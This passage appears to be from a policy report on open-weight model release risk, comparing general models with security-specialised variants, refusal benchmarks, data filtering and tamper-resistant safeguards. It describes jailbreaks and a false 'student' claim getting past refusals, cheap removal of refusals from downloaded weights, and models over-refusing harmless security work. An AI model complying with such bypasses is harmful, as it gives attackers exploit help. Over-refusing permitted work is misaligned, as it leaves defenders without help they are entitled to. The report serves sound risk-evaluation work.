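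Support for the method has grown faster than its use. Tse and colleagues call worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step" for open-weight releases. They also recommend that developers test other ways of altering a model, such as editing its weights directly or merging it with another model. Casper and colleagues also consider such tests necessary for judging real-world risk.

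The academic paper *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) applies the idea to models built for biology rather than general use. It reports that attackers may be able to recover harmful capabilities by fine-tuning, even when the developer has filtered the training data. It also measures how well a retrained model handles biological sequences that were not in its training data. This shows how much an attacker gains from limited data, which OpenAI's study did not try to measure.

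Few developers have done this, probably partly because it takes staff and time. A smaller company may not have a reinforcement learning team to spare, and a good test delays the release. Developers also have little incentive to find a problem, because a high score on a thorough test would oblige them to hold back the model or justify releasing it. If they skip the test, they can still report a reassuring refusal rate.

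### What a sound test would record

Readers can judge a worst-case test only if they know how hard the developer tried to raise the variant's offensive capability. The table lists what a developer should record and how much of it OpenAI published for gpt-oss.

| Item | What to record | Published for gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Skill, money, data and time, all fixed before testing | Skilled, with a seven-figure computing budget; no time limit |
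| Budget used | Computing and staff time, including failed runs | No figures |
| Data | Sources, size and overlap with the tests | 264 security challenges; a list of biology sources without a total size |
| Learning curve | Scores at several points in training, with the computing used by each | An example curve for biology, without computing costs |
| Tools | Supporting software and number of attempts allowed | Browser, terminal and several ways of using extra attempts |
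| Stopping rule | The condition for ending training | For security, the score on a separate set of challenges; none given for biology |
| Threshold | The score that would change the release decision | Kept private for biology |
| Outside review | Who reviewed the test, what they could see and whether they ran anything | Three reviewers of the method; SecureBio also tested the model |

The learning curve matters most when the final score is just below the threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer will not release a model whose worst-case variant scores 60. Its variant scores 44 after $100,000 of training, 48 after $200,000 and 52 after $400,000. The developer stops there and reports 52. Each doubling of the budget has added four points, so an attacker with $1.6 million could expect to reach 60. If the last two scores had both been 48, spending more on the same method would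 probably not help, although a different method still might.

A stopping rule chosen in advance prevents a developer from ending the training as soon as it gets an acceptable score. OpenAI used such a rule for security, based on the model's score on Cybench, a public set of challenges that it used for neither training nor the final test. This protects against training the model for so long that it gets worse. It does not show that the score would also have levelled off with a larger dataset or a different method, so the rule should set how many methods the developer has to try as well as when to stop each one.

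Zhang compares fixing the attacker's resources beforehand to the plans that medical researchers file before a trial, which make it harder to change the question once the results are in. Fixing the threshold beforehand has the same benefit. METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and keep them unchanged from one model to the next. Because new tests appear, it suggests as a compromise that developers share any revised threshold with the public or outside reviewers before running the evaluation that uses it.

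Outside reviewers could also test the model themselves instead of only reading a draft. Tse and colleagues recommend audits with full access to the model's weights and internal workings. A reviewer with that access and some computing power could try their own training method for a few weeks. If the resulting model beat the developer's score by a wide margin, the developer would know that its estimate was too low while it could still withhold the weights.

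Test results also go out of date. Tse and colleagues want developers to retest after any important change to the training data, post-training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. Under this rule, a worst-case test of GLM-5.2 would not have been enough to clear GLM-5.3 for release, even though the two share a base.

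## General models compared with their specialised variants

Few developers have trained a worst-case version of their own model, but several have trained security models for defenders. Comparing each of these with the general model it came from gives a rough idea of how much further training adds. But nobody designed these comparisons as experiments, and most involve two changes at once, because the variant is usually more skilled and also refuses less.

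### Differences in willingness

OpenAI has the longest series of general models paired with specialised variants. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, counts four cybersecurity models that the company released in 2026, in April, June, August and November. OpenAI described the first, GPT-5.4-Cyber, as having extra cyber capabilities and fewer restrictions, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT maker launches special version that is better at hacking* (2026).

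The models differ greatly in how often they comply with advanced security requests. In OpenAI's August test, GPT-5.6 Sol completed about 2% of these requests, GPT-5.5-Cyber 57% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95%. OpenAI chose the requests, and TechRadar reports in *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* that it could not verify the results. The test measures how often a model responds, so a completed request may not have produced a working exploit.

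An early preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, from May, comes closest to differing from the general model only in refusing fewer requests. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* says the company trained the preview mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* also reported that the variant was less restricted but no smarter.

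OpenAI illustrated the difference between three versions of GPT-5.5 with a flaw that was already public. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write an exploit for it. The version for vetted defenders wrote one but would not use it on a live server, while GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared an attack on a live server and tried it on a test system. If OpenAI's account is right, the general model had nearly all the skill that GPT-5.5-Cyber displayed.

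### Differences in skill

The full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in June, and it did score higher than GPT-5.5. To judge how much of a gap like this comes from skill, suppose a model attempts a share *a* of the tasks in a test and succeeds at a share *q* of those it attempts. Then:

score = a × q

Refusals lower *a* and lack of skill lowers *q*, so a general model as skilled as its variant could still score lower because it refuses some tasks. If the variant attempts every task and the refused tasks are about as hard as the others, the refusal rate that would explain the whole gap is 1 − (general model's score ÷ variant's score). The last column of the table gives this rate for two of OpenAI's pairs.

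| Pair | Test | General model | Variant | Refusals that would explain the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber (June) | CyberGym | 81.8% | 85.6% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber (June) | SEC-bench Pro, another security benchmark | 63.1% | 69.8% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber (June) | ExploitGym | 25.95% | 39.5% | 34% |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber | ExploitGym | 42.4% | 48.5% | 13% |
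| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber | Web penetration testing (share of flaws found) | 32% | 40.3% | 21% |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber | RemoteExploitBench | Refused every task | 95% | 100% |

Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports the June scores. OpenAI called the June model more capable and more permissive, so some of the 13.6-point gain on ExploitGym probably comes from greater skill. But if GPT-5.5 refused a third of the tasks, refusals alone could account for the gain. Developers that publish such scores should also publish the number of refusals.

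RemoteExploitBench is the extreme case. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, which implies that the benchmark has about 20. Astra refused every task, even in the configuration for approved defenders, so its result does not measure its skill.

GPT-6 Cyber does seem more skilled on other tests. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), OpenAI said the model beat Astra on most cyber tasks, including those Astra attempted without refusing. But the gain looks modest. GPT-6 Cyber's 6.1-point lead on ExploitGym has a standard error of about 2.3 points if OpenAI used all 898 tasks, so the lead is probably real but could be as small as two points. Irregular, the evaluation company that tested GLM-5.3, found GPT-6 Cyber broadly comparable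 to Astra.

GPT-5.6-Cyber and Sol were also close, each winning some of OpenAI's tests. The variant did better on a test of finding the most severe new flaws in current software and accurately judging their severity. OpenAI credits the specialised training, but notes that GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason at greater length than Sol and uses more tokens. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the extra reasoning. OpenAI concluded that the variant had improved on some tasks it was directly trained for, but not by enough to move it from High to Critical.

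### Matching the test settings

Comparing scores from different announcements can reverse the ranking of two models. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on ExploitGym in June, and the published score for its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, is 32.1%. But when OpenAI ran both models side by side in August, GPT-5.6-Cyber scored higher. OpenAI had moved the benchmark to a new internal implementation since June, so the June score is effectively from a different test.

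Z.ai's figures for the same benchmark are just as misleading when compared with OpenAI's. OpenAI ran both GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol itself and found GPT-5.6-Cyber ahead. But the *GLM-5.3* model card reports 293 tasks in six hours for Sol, which is about a third of the total and slightly more than GPT-5.6-Cyber's 32.1%, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the security training had achieved nothing.

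The more recent ExploitGym scores are 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, 42.4% for Astra and 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber. Assuming OpenAI tested all three in the same way, general progress between the two generations mattered more than specialisation. Astra, the new general model, beat the previous specialist by 10.3 points, and specialised training added another 6.1.

In a widely reported comparison, OpenAI's automated pipeline produced working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel with GPT-6 Cyber, against 166 in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. This compares a new specialised variant with an older general model, so the nearly sixfold increase may reflect both the newer model and the security training. Only a run with Astra could show how much came from the security training.

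Astra already scores 100% on ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, so the benchmark can no longer measure any additional skill its specialised variant has.

### General models that need no variant

GPT-6 Cyber's lead over OpenAI's general models may have lasted less than two weeks. OpenAI announced the variant on 5 November and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI rates those two general models in the card as its strongest releases so far for security work. If that ranking includes GPT-6 Cyber, which was at first available only to selected customers, OpenAI's general models had already overtaken it.

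General models can now also carry out whole intrusions. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest simulated network, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route to the goal. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so fewer refusals are unlikely to explain the improvement from Sol to Astra.

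A successful run typically cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The test network had automated protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems responding to the attack. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, a step AISI had meant to require. The result therefore doesn't show that Astra could break into a well-defended company. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concluded that offensive use of the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

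A developer in OpenAI's position would gain little safety by publishing the weights of a model like Astra and keeping only the Cyber version private. The general model is already so close to the Cyber version in capability that an outsider could get most of the benefit just by removing its refusals.

### Two GLM models from one base

OpenAI hosts the models in its pairs, so outsiders cannot retrain them at will. The GLM pair is closer to the laboratory's problem because Z.ai published the weights of both models. The two share a pretrained base, and Z.ai attributes the whole improvement to post-training. On exploit tasks, the improvement probably came from greater skill rather than fewer refusals, because GLM-5.2 already rarely refused them.

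Z.ai did not present GLM-5.3 as a security model. Its score rose from 46.2 to 66.9 on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, and from 19.4 to 42.5 on SWE-Marathon, which tests long programming jobs. Z.ai reports that the model's cyber capability developed faster than expected as post-training was scaled up. This suggests that a team trying mainly to make an open model a better programmer could also make it much better at exploits, and might not notice until it ran security tests.

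The weights of GLM-5.2 had been public for about two months when GLM-5.3 appeared. In the notation used earlier, if M is GLM-5.2 and B is at least what Z.ai spent on the later training, C∗(M, B) was probably close to GLM-5.3's score or above it. This is uncertain because Z.ai does not specify whether it trained GLM-5.3 from the finished GLM-5.2 or from the pretrained base. If it used the base, anyone starting from the finished model would have had a slightly different starting point, though hardly a worse one for this purpose.

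Z.ai has not published the cost of that training, so it is harder to judge whether anyone else could have afforded it. The model's size, 753 billion parameters, gives a rough minimum for the hardware. Standard methods of training every parameter need about 16 bytes of memory for each one, to hold its value, the latest adjustment to it and several running records. That comes to 12 terabytes, or about 150 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. At $2 an hour per chip, the rate assumed earlier for gpt-oss, they would cost a little over $200,000 a month.

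The actual cost would be higher, because reinforcement learning also needs machines to generate practice attempts, and some runs fail. Staff and training tasks could cost more than the chips. Training only low-rank adapters would need much less memory, but nobody has shown that adapters could produce a gain as large as Z.ai's.

On these numbers, another AI company, a state agency or a well-funded security firm could plausibly have done comparable work on GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026, but a small criminal group almost certainly could not. The Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3 is consistent with this. It records 410,074 downloads in a month but lists only three fine-tuned versions. Private fine-tunes, which matter most for misuse, would not appear there.

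The small group didn't need to do the training anyway, because Z.ai did it and published the result. By late August the group could download a model several times better at building exploits than the one available in June. When a developer keeps improving and publishing the same base model, the cost of repeating that work limits the capability outsiders can reach only until the next release.

### Variants made by other companies

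Companies also train security variants of models they did not make, such as Cantina's apex-flash-1, an open-weight model fine-tuned for security work. These variants are more direct evidence than GPT-6 Cyber of the capability outsiders can reach, because their makers have to work from someone else's weights. However, Cantina's results are self-reported. An independent test of apex-flash-1 and its starting model, with the same tools and time limits, would be much better evidence of what the fine-tuning added.

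Antares is a family of small models that locate flaws in code. Cisco's Foundation AI group built them on IBM's open-weight Granite 4.0 models, and fdtn-ai's *antares-350m* describes the training and results. The group first fine-tuned each model on examples of security reasoning and code searches, then trained it with reinforcement learning on software projects with known flaws.

In Cisco's test, a model receives a software project and a general category of flaw, such as flaws that let users run system commands. It can run up to 15 commands to search the code before it submits a list of affected files. Precision is the share of submitted files that are correct, and recall is the share of affected files that the model finds. Each of the 500 tasks gets an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

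| Model | Parameters | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | Not published | 0.229 | 0.310 | 0.221 |
| Antares-3B | 3 billion | 0.223 | 0.303 | 0.221 |
| Antares-1B | 1 billion | 0.209 | 0.262 | 0.224 |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 0.186 | 0.226 | 0.186 |
| Antares-350M | 350 million | 0.135 | 0.136 | 0.178 |
| Granite 4.0 350M, before Cisco's training | 350 million | 0.001 | – | – |

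A 3-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, nearly matched one of the best hosted models of mid-2026. Training the smallest version took eight H100 chips, which would cost $16 an hour at the same assumed price. Cisco does not say how long training lasted. That version finished all 500 tasks in about 11 minutes on a single chip, for less than 40 cents of computing.

The smallest Antares model learned less about security than its jump from 0.001 to 0.135 suggests. A model that submits no valid list scores zero, so some of the improvement probably came from learning to issue commands and submit an answer. GPT-5 scored only 0.048 on the same test, half as much as the smaller GPT-5 Mini, which also suggests that the scores depend on more than security knowledge. Fine-tuning on examples alone accounted for most of the smallest Antares model's gain, raising its score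 to 0.108.

Antares shows that a specialised variant can excel at a security task without giving cause for alarm about the general model. Cisco did not design Antares to build exploits or test whether it could. Every project in the test contained a known flaw, and the model was told which category of flaw to look for. An attacker searching new code has neither advantage. Antares also does poorly on large projects and on flaws that require an understanding of how the code behaves. Even the 3-billion-parameter version is right about fewer than one in three of the files it submits.

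Antares is not a good reason to hold back Granite. Antares-3B beats GLM-5.2 at locating flaws, but GLM-5.2 can also build working exploits, so the result does not show that GLM-5.2 is safer than Granite. A laboratory with an expert variant should compare it with the general model at each stage of an attack and give most weight to exploitation and whole intrusions.

### How far a general model is from its variant

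The gap in skill looks small between GPT-5.6 and Sol's security version, and between Astra and GPT-6 Cyber. In each case the general model was already strong at exploits, and specialised training made it modestly more skilled and much less likely to refuse. The May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber suggests the same pattern, although the evidence is mostly OpenAI's description of how it trained the model.

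GLM-5.2 was much less skilled than GLM-5.3, though the two were only about two months apart. Z.ai had the staff and computing power to close that gap. Whether anyone else could do so will remain uncertain until somebody publishes the cost of the training or repeats it.

Neither the June scores for GPT-5.5-Cyber nor the Linux results can show how large the skill gap is, because refusals may affect one comparison and a change of model generation affects the other. The apex-flash-1 results need an independent test before they can support an estimate.

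The gaps may differ because the general models had already received different amounts of relevant training. OpenAI's general models and gpt-oss had been through extensive reinforcement learning, and extra security training added fairly little. GLM-5.2 evidently had more room to improve, and the smallest Granite model started with almost none of the relevant skills. This explanation is a guess based on a handful of cases with different methods and tests. If it is right, a laboratory should be most cautious about relying on a low score when its model has had little post-training, because outsiders may be able to add the missing training.

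Companies tend to announce specialised variants that work and not those that fail, so published comparisons with general models probably overstate what an average attempt at specialisation achieves. This bias matters less for a release decision than for other purposes, because one successful variant is enough to spread the capability if its maker shares the weights.

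## What a general model's safeguards show, and which survive release

OpenAI can rely on GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals because it hosts the model. A laboratory that publishes its general model needs to know which safeguards still work when somebody else runs it.

### What each safeguard does before and after release

Trained refusals are part of the weights, so a hosted model can refuse a request that the filters missed. A downloaded copy refuses in the same way until its user changes the weights.

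Input and output filters are separate programs that check each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user. Whoever hosts the model can improve the filters when someone finds a way around them, or withdraw a faulty model. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which in April 2025 went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. A developer can publish filters along with the weights, but anyone running the model can leave them out.

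Account monitoring can catch an attacker who splits a harmful job into innocent-looking requests. It also limits how many times an attacker can try. As a hypothetical example, suppose a filter misses one harmful request in 100. An attacker with 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. If the host closes the account after three blocked requests, the chance falls to about 3% per account. Account monitoring doesn't work against someone running the weights privately, because there is no account to monitor or close.

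UK AISI notes that monitoring, filters and bans require control over access to the model, so a developer cannot apply them to everyone once the weights are public. Companies that sell access to open models can still apply their own safeguards, but an attacker can choose a less strict company or run the model on rented hardware.

A host can vet users and give different people different versions of a model. For example, the Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen explain that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations. Mythos 5 is Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards. A developer that releases weights can vet the people who receive them early, but can't vet users once anyone can download them.

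Licence terms can forbid misuse whether a model is hosted or released as open weights. A host can enforce them by closing accounts, whereas the publisher of open weights has to identify the offender and go to court. Established companies will probably obey the terms without enforcement, but a ransomware gang won't.

The developer can also remove hazardous material from the training data. Unlike the other safeguards, this leaves nothing for a user to switch off, because the knowledge is missing from every copy. An attacker has to put it back or supply it with each request.

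### How often the GLM models refuse

GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark. This is good evidence that Opus was the safer hosted product. But the refusals also left Opus's cyber skill unmeasured, and an outsider with the weights would care mainly about that skill.

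CAISI got a more mixed result for GLM-5.2. It asked the model 30 questions about cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them. Jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusals, helped little. Even the most effective of the 30 public ones CAISI tried tended to make the answers less detailed.

Yet the same model refused none of CAISI's ten ExploitBench tasks, which are technical and state no criminal purpose. An attacker can also leave the purpose out of a request, and CAISI concluded that the safeguards do not fully prevent offensive help unless the request is overtly malicious.

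A single refusal rate for "biology" or "cyber" means little without knowing which questions were asked. In biology, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models it tested, though much more often than the American ones. SaferAI's finding of no refusals at all came from a different set of tasks.

Z.ai spent two extra weeks on safety work before publishing GLM-5.3, but the released model hardly refuses more often. Help Net Security reported that Irregular tested the official version on its 13 attack scenarios and saw no refusals. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

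Those bypass rates imply that GLM-5.3 refuses some requests, presumably the openly malicious ones. Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with its own models warrants some caution because Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Irregular's result supports the same conclusion.

### Telling safe requests from risky ones

A model can get a perfect refusal score by refusing everything. CyberDualEval, the benchmark by Saebo and colleagues, also measures how much legitimate work a model refuses. It covers 430 known vulnerabilities, with three separate tasks for each: explaining the flaw, writing a demonstration that triggers it, and writing a full exploit.

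The benchmark counts every explanation as safe and every exploit as risky. The demonstrations are harder to classify, because one might only crash a program, leaving an attacker with months of work, while another is already most of an attack. Three security experts scored each demonstration from 1 to 4 by how close it would bring someone to unauthorised access. Counting levels 1 and 2 as safe gives 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

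The scale seems to measure something real. With a working demonstration at level 4, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash could exploit 26 of 27 flaws, up from 15. At level 3, the number rose only from 14 to 17 out of 24.

| Models | Lower-risk demonstrations refused | Higher-risk demonstrations refused | Risky requests completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra | 100% | 100% | 0% |
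| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93% | 76% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4% | 13% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3, MiMo V2.6 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Almost none | Almost none | 59–64% |

*The last column covers only tasks whose answers the researchers could check. The three open-weight models refused between none and ten of all 1,290 requests each.*

None of the ten models was good at distinguishing harmless demonstrations from dangerous ones. The five strictest refused every demonstration, even the harmless ones, and some explanations too. Opus 4.8 was more likely to refuse a harmless demonstration than a dangerous one.

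Saebo and colleagues summarise this with refusal quality, which is the share of safe requests a model accepts, plus the share of risky ones it refuses, minus 1. Accepting everything and refusing everything both score 0, and perfect judgement scores 1. A crude rule of always explaining and never demonstrating would score 0.733. The best model, Astra, scored 0.724 because it followed nearly the same rule but also refused five explanations.

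Part of the difficulty is that experts disagree about which demonstrations are risky. Any two experts agreed on whether a demonstration was safe or risky only 82% of the time on average, so no filter could satisfy all of them. The researchers ran each model only once per request, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

On a subset of 50 flaws, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly refused 54.5% of risky requests, but only 20.8% when the request opened with an unverified claim to be a student on a security course. The same claim reduced the share of safe requests that Opus 5.5 accepted from 53.4% to 37.0%, and it still refused all the risky ones. A host that wants to treat defenders differently needs to verify who they are, since the model cannot reliably identify them from what they write.

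### What a refusal score says about an open release

In CyberDualEval, 5,586 of the closed models' 5,614 refusals came from the provider's filters or from a switch to another model. Both protections would disappear if the provider published the weights. All ten refusals recorded for MiMo V2.6 Pro, an open model, also came from the company hosting it, so someone running it privately would have seen none.

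This does not show that the closed models would have helped with the filters off, because a filter that acts first hides what the model would have done. All of GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals in this benchmark came from filters, but in OpenAI's own test the model refused nearly all advanced requests without them. To find out how much the trained refusals contribute, a developer has to test the model without its filters.

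Even the model's own refusals offer limited protection after release. If the weights are open, an outsider can cheaply remove the refusals with little loss of skill. Kumari reports that Anthropic assessed an altered GLM-5.3 and found that it refused less but still did most of its normal tasks.

In the earlier notation, the version of M without refusals belongs to R(M, B) even when the budget B is very small, so reachable capability is at least as high as that version's score. For example, the original gpt-oss-120b scored zero on the long biological threat questions. That score measured the released model's default behaviour and gives almost no information about what an attacker could get from it.

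A good refusal score is thus evidence about a hosted product but only weak evidence about an open-weight release. A bad score is more informative because it shows that people can misuse the model immediately, without technical skill. CAISI treats its refusal results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse, because it tested only prompts and did not alter the weights.

Refusal counts can overstate protection on hosted services too. Saebo and colleagues found 12 cases in which Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had already saved a working demonstration or exploit in its files when a refusal ended the task. Opus 4.8 used an average of about 247,000 tokens before refusing, whereas nearly all of Astra's refusals were immediate. For long tasks, a developer should check what the user is left with as well as whether the model refused.

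### Filtering the pretraining data

A model that never learned a hazardous subject has no hidden skill in it for an attacker to uncover. Casper and colleagues point to evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and that removing knowledge afterwards is difficult. Keeping hazardous material out of the pretraining data is therefore better than trying to remove the knowledge later.

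O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. To limit the computing that filtering required, they used a list of terms to pick out suspicious documents, then had a classifier examine those more closely. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

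The filtered models knew much less about the hazardous topics and did about as well as the others on unrelated subjects. The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by earlier methods applied after pretraining.

The main weakness of filtering is that the model can still use information it is given. In the same study, the models used hazardous material when the researchers included it in the prompt, as a search tool might. An attacker with a folder of scientific papers, or a browser like the one OpenAI gave gpt-oss, can fill some of the gaps that filtering leaves in the model's knowledge.

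It is also unclear how well the result carries over to the largest models. GLM-5.3 has more than 100 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment, and Casper and colleagues say that larger models might need more extensive filtering because they may learn more from each example. If a large model can learn the filtered material from a few missed documents, the filter has to catch almost all of it.

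Other attempts at filtering data, including OpenAI's with gpt-oss, have gone less well. Casper and colleagues can't easily tell why some filters work and others don't, because developers often don't report how much data they removed or how much computing they used. They interpret the evidence as showing that removing a whole scientific field has a more lasting effect than removing a niche topic or examples of bad behaviour. Several of them also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, so it would be useful for other groups to repeat that experiment on bigger models.

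Data filtering has to happen before pretraining. A laboratory that already has a finished coding model and an expert variant can add it only by training a new base model, which is usually the most expensive part of making a model.

### Why filtering suits biology better than cybersecurity

A coding assistant does not need most of virology. The hazardous parts of biology are in a fairly small, recognisable set of papers and protocols, and most users would never notice if the developer filtered them out of the training data. Some biologists would, but the developer can largely confine the loss of knowledge to one field.

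Exploiting software takes knowledge that a good programmer also needs: how a program uses memory, what happens when input breaks the programmer's assumptions, and how to read unfamiliar code and find out why it fails. A developer could filter published exploits and hacking tutorials out of the training data, but removing this broader knowledge would make the model a worse programmer. A model that had never read about attacks would also be worse at preventing them.

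Removing the published exploits might not achieve much either, because the models that Lee and Brumley tested drew on general techniques, many of which appear in textbooks and ordinary security documentation. Casper and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering can limit harmful capabilities that are closely tied to beneficial ones, and their example is offensive hacking and defensive security.

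GLM-5.3's gains from post-training suggest that much of the skill also comes from practice. Filtering the pretraining data doesn't remove what a model learns by attempting tasks and having a computer check the results. An attacker can set up this practice more easily for security than for biology, where checking an answer may require a laboratory and weeks of work.

The laboratory with a coding model therefore can't expect much from filtering. Filtering might reduce the biological risk of the release, but the laboratory is concerned about the security variant, whose skill comes from the same programming ability that makes the general model worth publishing.

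### Training a model to resist tampering

Some researchers have tried to make safeguards that are hard to undo even when the attacker has the weights. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a training method that repeatedly simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model, then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The training also rewards the model for keeping its ordinary abilities.

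They applied the method to hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and to refusals. The protected models withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning that undid earlier safeguards, but their general performance fell somewhat.

This protection proved less durable when Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested it. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, they found that small changes to an attack's set-up could defeat it and other published defences. A defence trained against simulated attacks may learn to resist those attacks specifically, and a real attacker can try others. A developer estimating reachable capability may likewise fail to test the methods an attacker would use.

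A defence could be valuable even if it only made harmful fine-tuning more expensive. For example, if restoring a skill cost $500,000 instead of $500 (both figures are invented), most small groups could not afford it.

But the defence has to hold for years, without updates, against the most capable person willing to share a copy of the model with its safeguards removed. No published evidence comes close to showing that any method can do this.

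In cybersecurity, making it hard to improve a coding model's exploit skill could also hinder everyone who wants to fine-tune it for programming. By comparison, making it hard to restore a filtered-out fact about a virus leaves ordinary fine-tuning mostly unaffected.

### What refusals still do after release

Most people who use an open model have no reason to alter it, and many reach it through an app or a hosting company and never handle the weights. By default, they get the refusal behaviour the developer chose. A bored teenager who asks the unaltered model to attack a school's network will probably get a refusal and may give up. GLM-5.2 refused most overtly malicious questions even when CAISI used public jailbreaks, which suggests that such defaults can hold against casual attempts.

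Nobody seems to have measured how many people give up. The effect depends on how easy it is to find an altered copy. Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose also sometimes weakens refusals, so a company that adapts the model for customer service could unintentionally offer the public a less guarded version.

Still, refusals take the developer little effort to include, and in Commey's comparison of policies, open weights with default safeguards came out best far more often than minimally restricted weights. Refusals mainly hinder defenders. If the published coding model refuses to write a demonstration that a hospital's security team needs, the team has to find an altered copy or alter the model itself, while a determined attacker will have done so already. To limit casual misuse without hindering defenders much, a developer could train the model to refuse openly malicious requests but help with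 ordinary security work, which is roughly how GLM-5.2 behaves.

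## Trials on current software and use after release

An attacker who strips the refusals from a downloaded model still has to make it work against software that people use now. Benchmarks only roughly indicate whether that is possible, because they mostly use flaws that maintainers have already fixed. Anthropic and Epoch AI have since tested GLM-5.3 on more current software. There is also a partial record of how defenders and attackers have used open models.

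### Anthropic's expert sessions

Researchers at Anthropic worked with GLM-5.3 on isolated machines to look for unreported flaws. Kumari describes a session in which the model found several flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that would let an attacker read any file on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. The model worked over a day, and the researcher apparently gave it less than an hour of attention. The team also found exploitable flaws in wireless drivers, graphics drivers and the software of network devices.

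GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, had an easier task. A researcher gave it public information about two known flaws, including a recently disclosed one in Chrome, and the model combined them into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of model time, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

An expert spent those 20 minutes, and knew which two flaws to supply and how to tell whether the finished exploit worked. A beginner with the same model might have chosen the wrong flaws or not noticed a failure. Anthropic could test how much of this expertise the model replaces by giving the same tasks to beginners using GLM-5.3 and to experts using an older model. A few successful sessions also can't establish a success rate. On ExploitBench, where Anthropic counted every attempt, GLM-5.3 completed an exploit about one time in eight.

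The $20.40 is the price of using Z.ai's own service, where the company can see the requests. An attacker who wants privacy has to run the model on other machines, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* objects that running an altered GLM-5.3 at a workable speed would take an enormous amount of computing. The objection holds for buying the hardware, but renting it for a day is fairly cheap. At one byte per parameter, the full model's weights take up 753 gigabytes and fit on two servers with eight H100 chips each. At the $2 an hour per chip assumed earlier, the two servers would cost about $770 a day, which would deter a bored teenager but hardly a criminal gang.

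### Epoch's trial on Firefox and Chrome

Firefox's developers work in public, so a fix often appears in the published code before users receive it. During this delay, called the patch gap, an attacker can study the fix to work out what was wrong. Anthropic's *n days*, an earlier study, chose Firefox because it is close to the best case for defenders. It downloads updates automatically, and its maker, Mozilla, had recently moved its small releases from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. The fixes in that study still had a median gap of 19 days before release.

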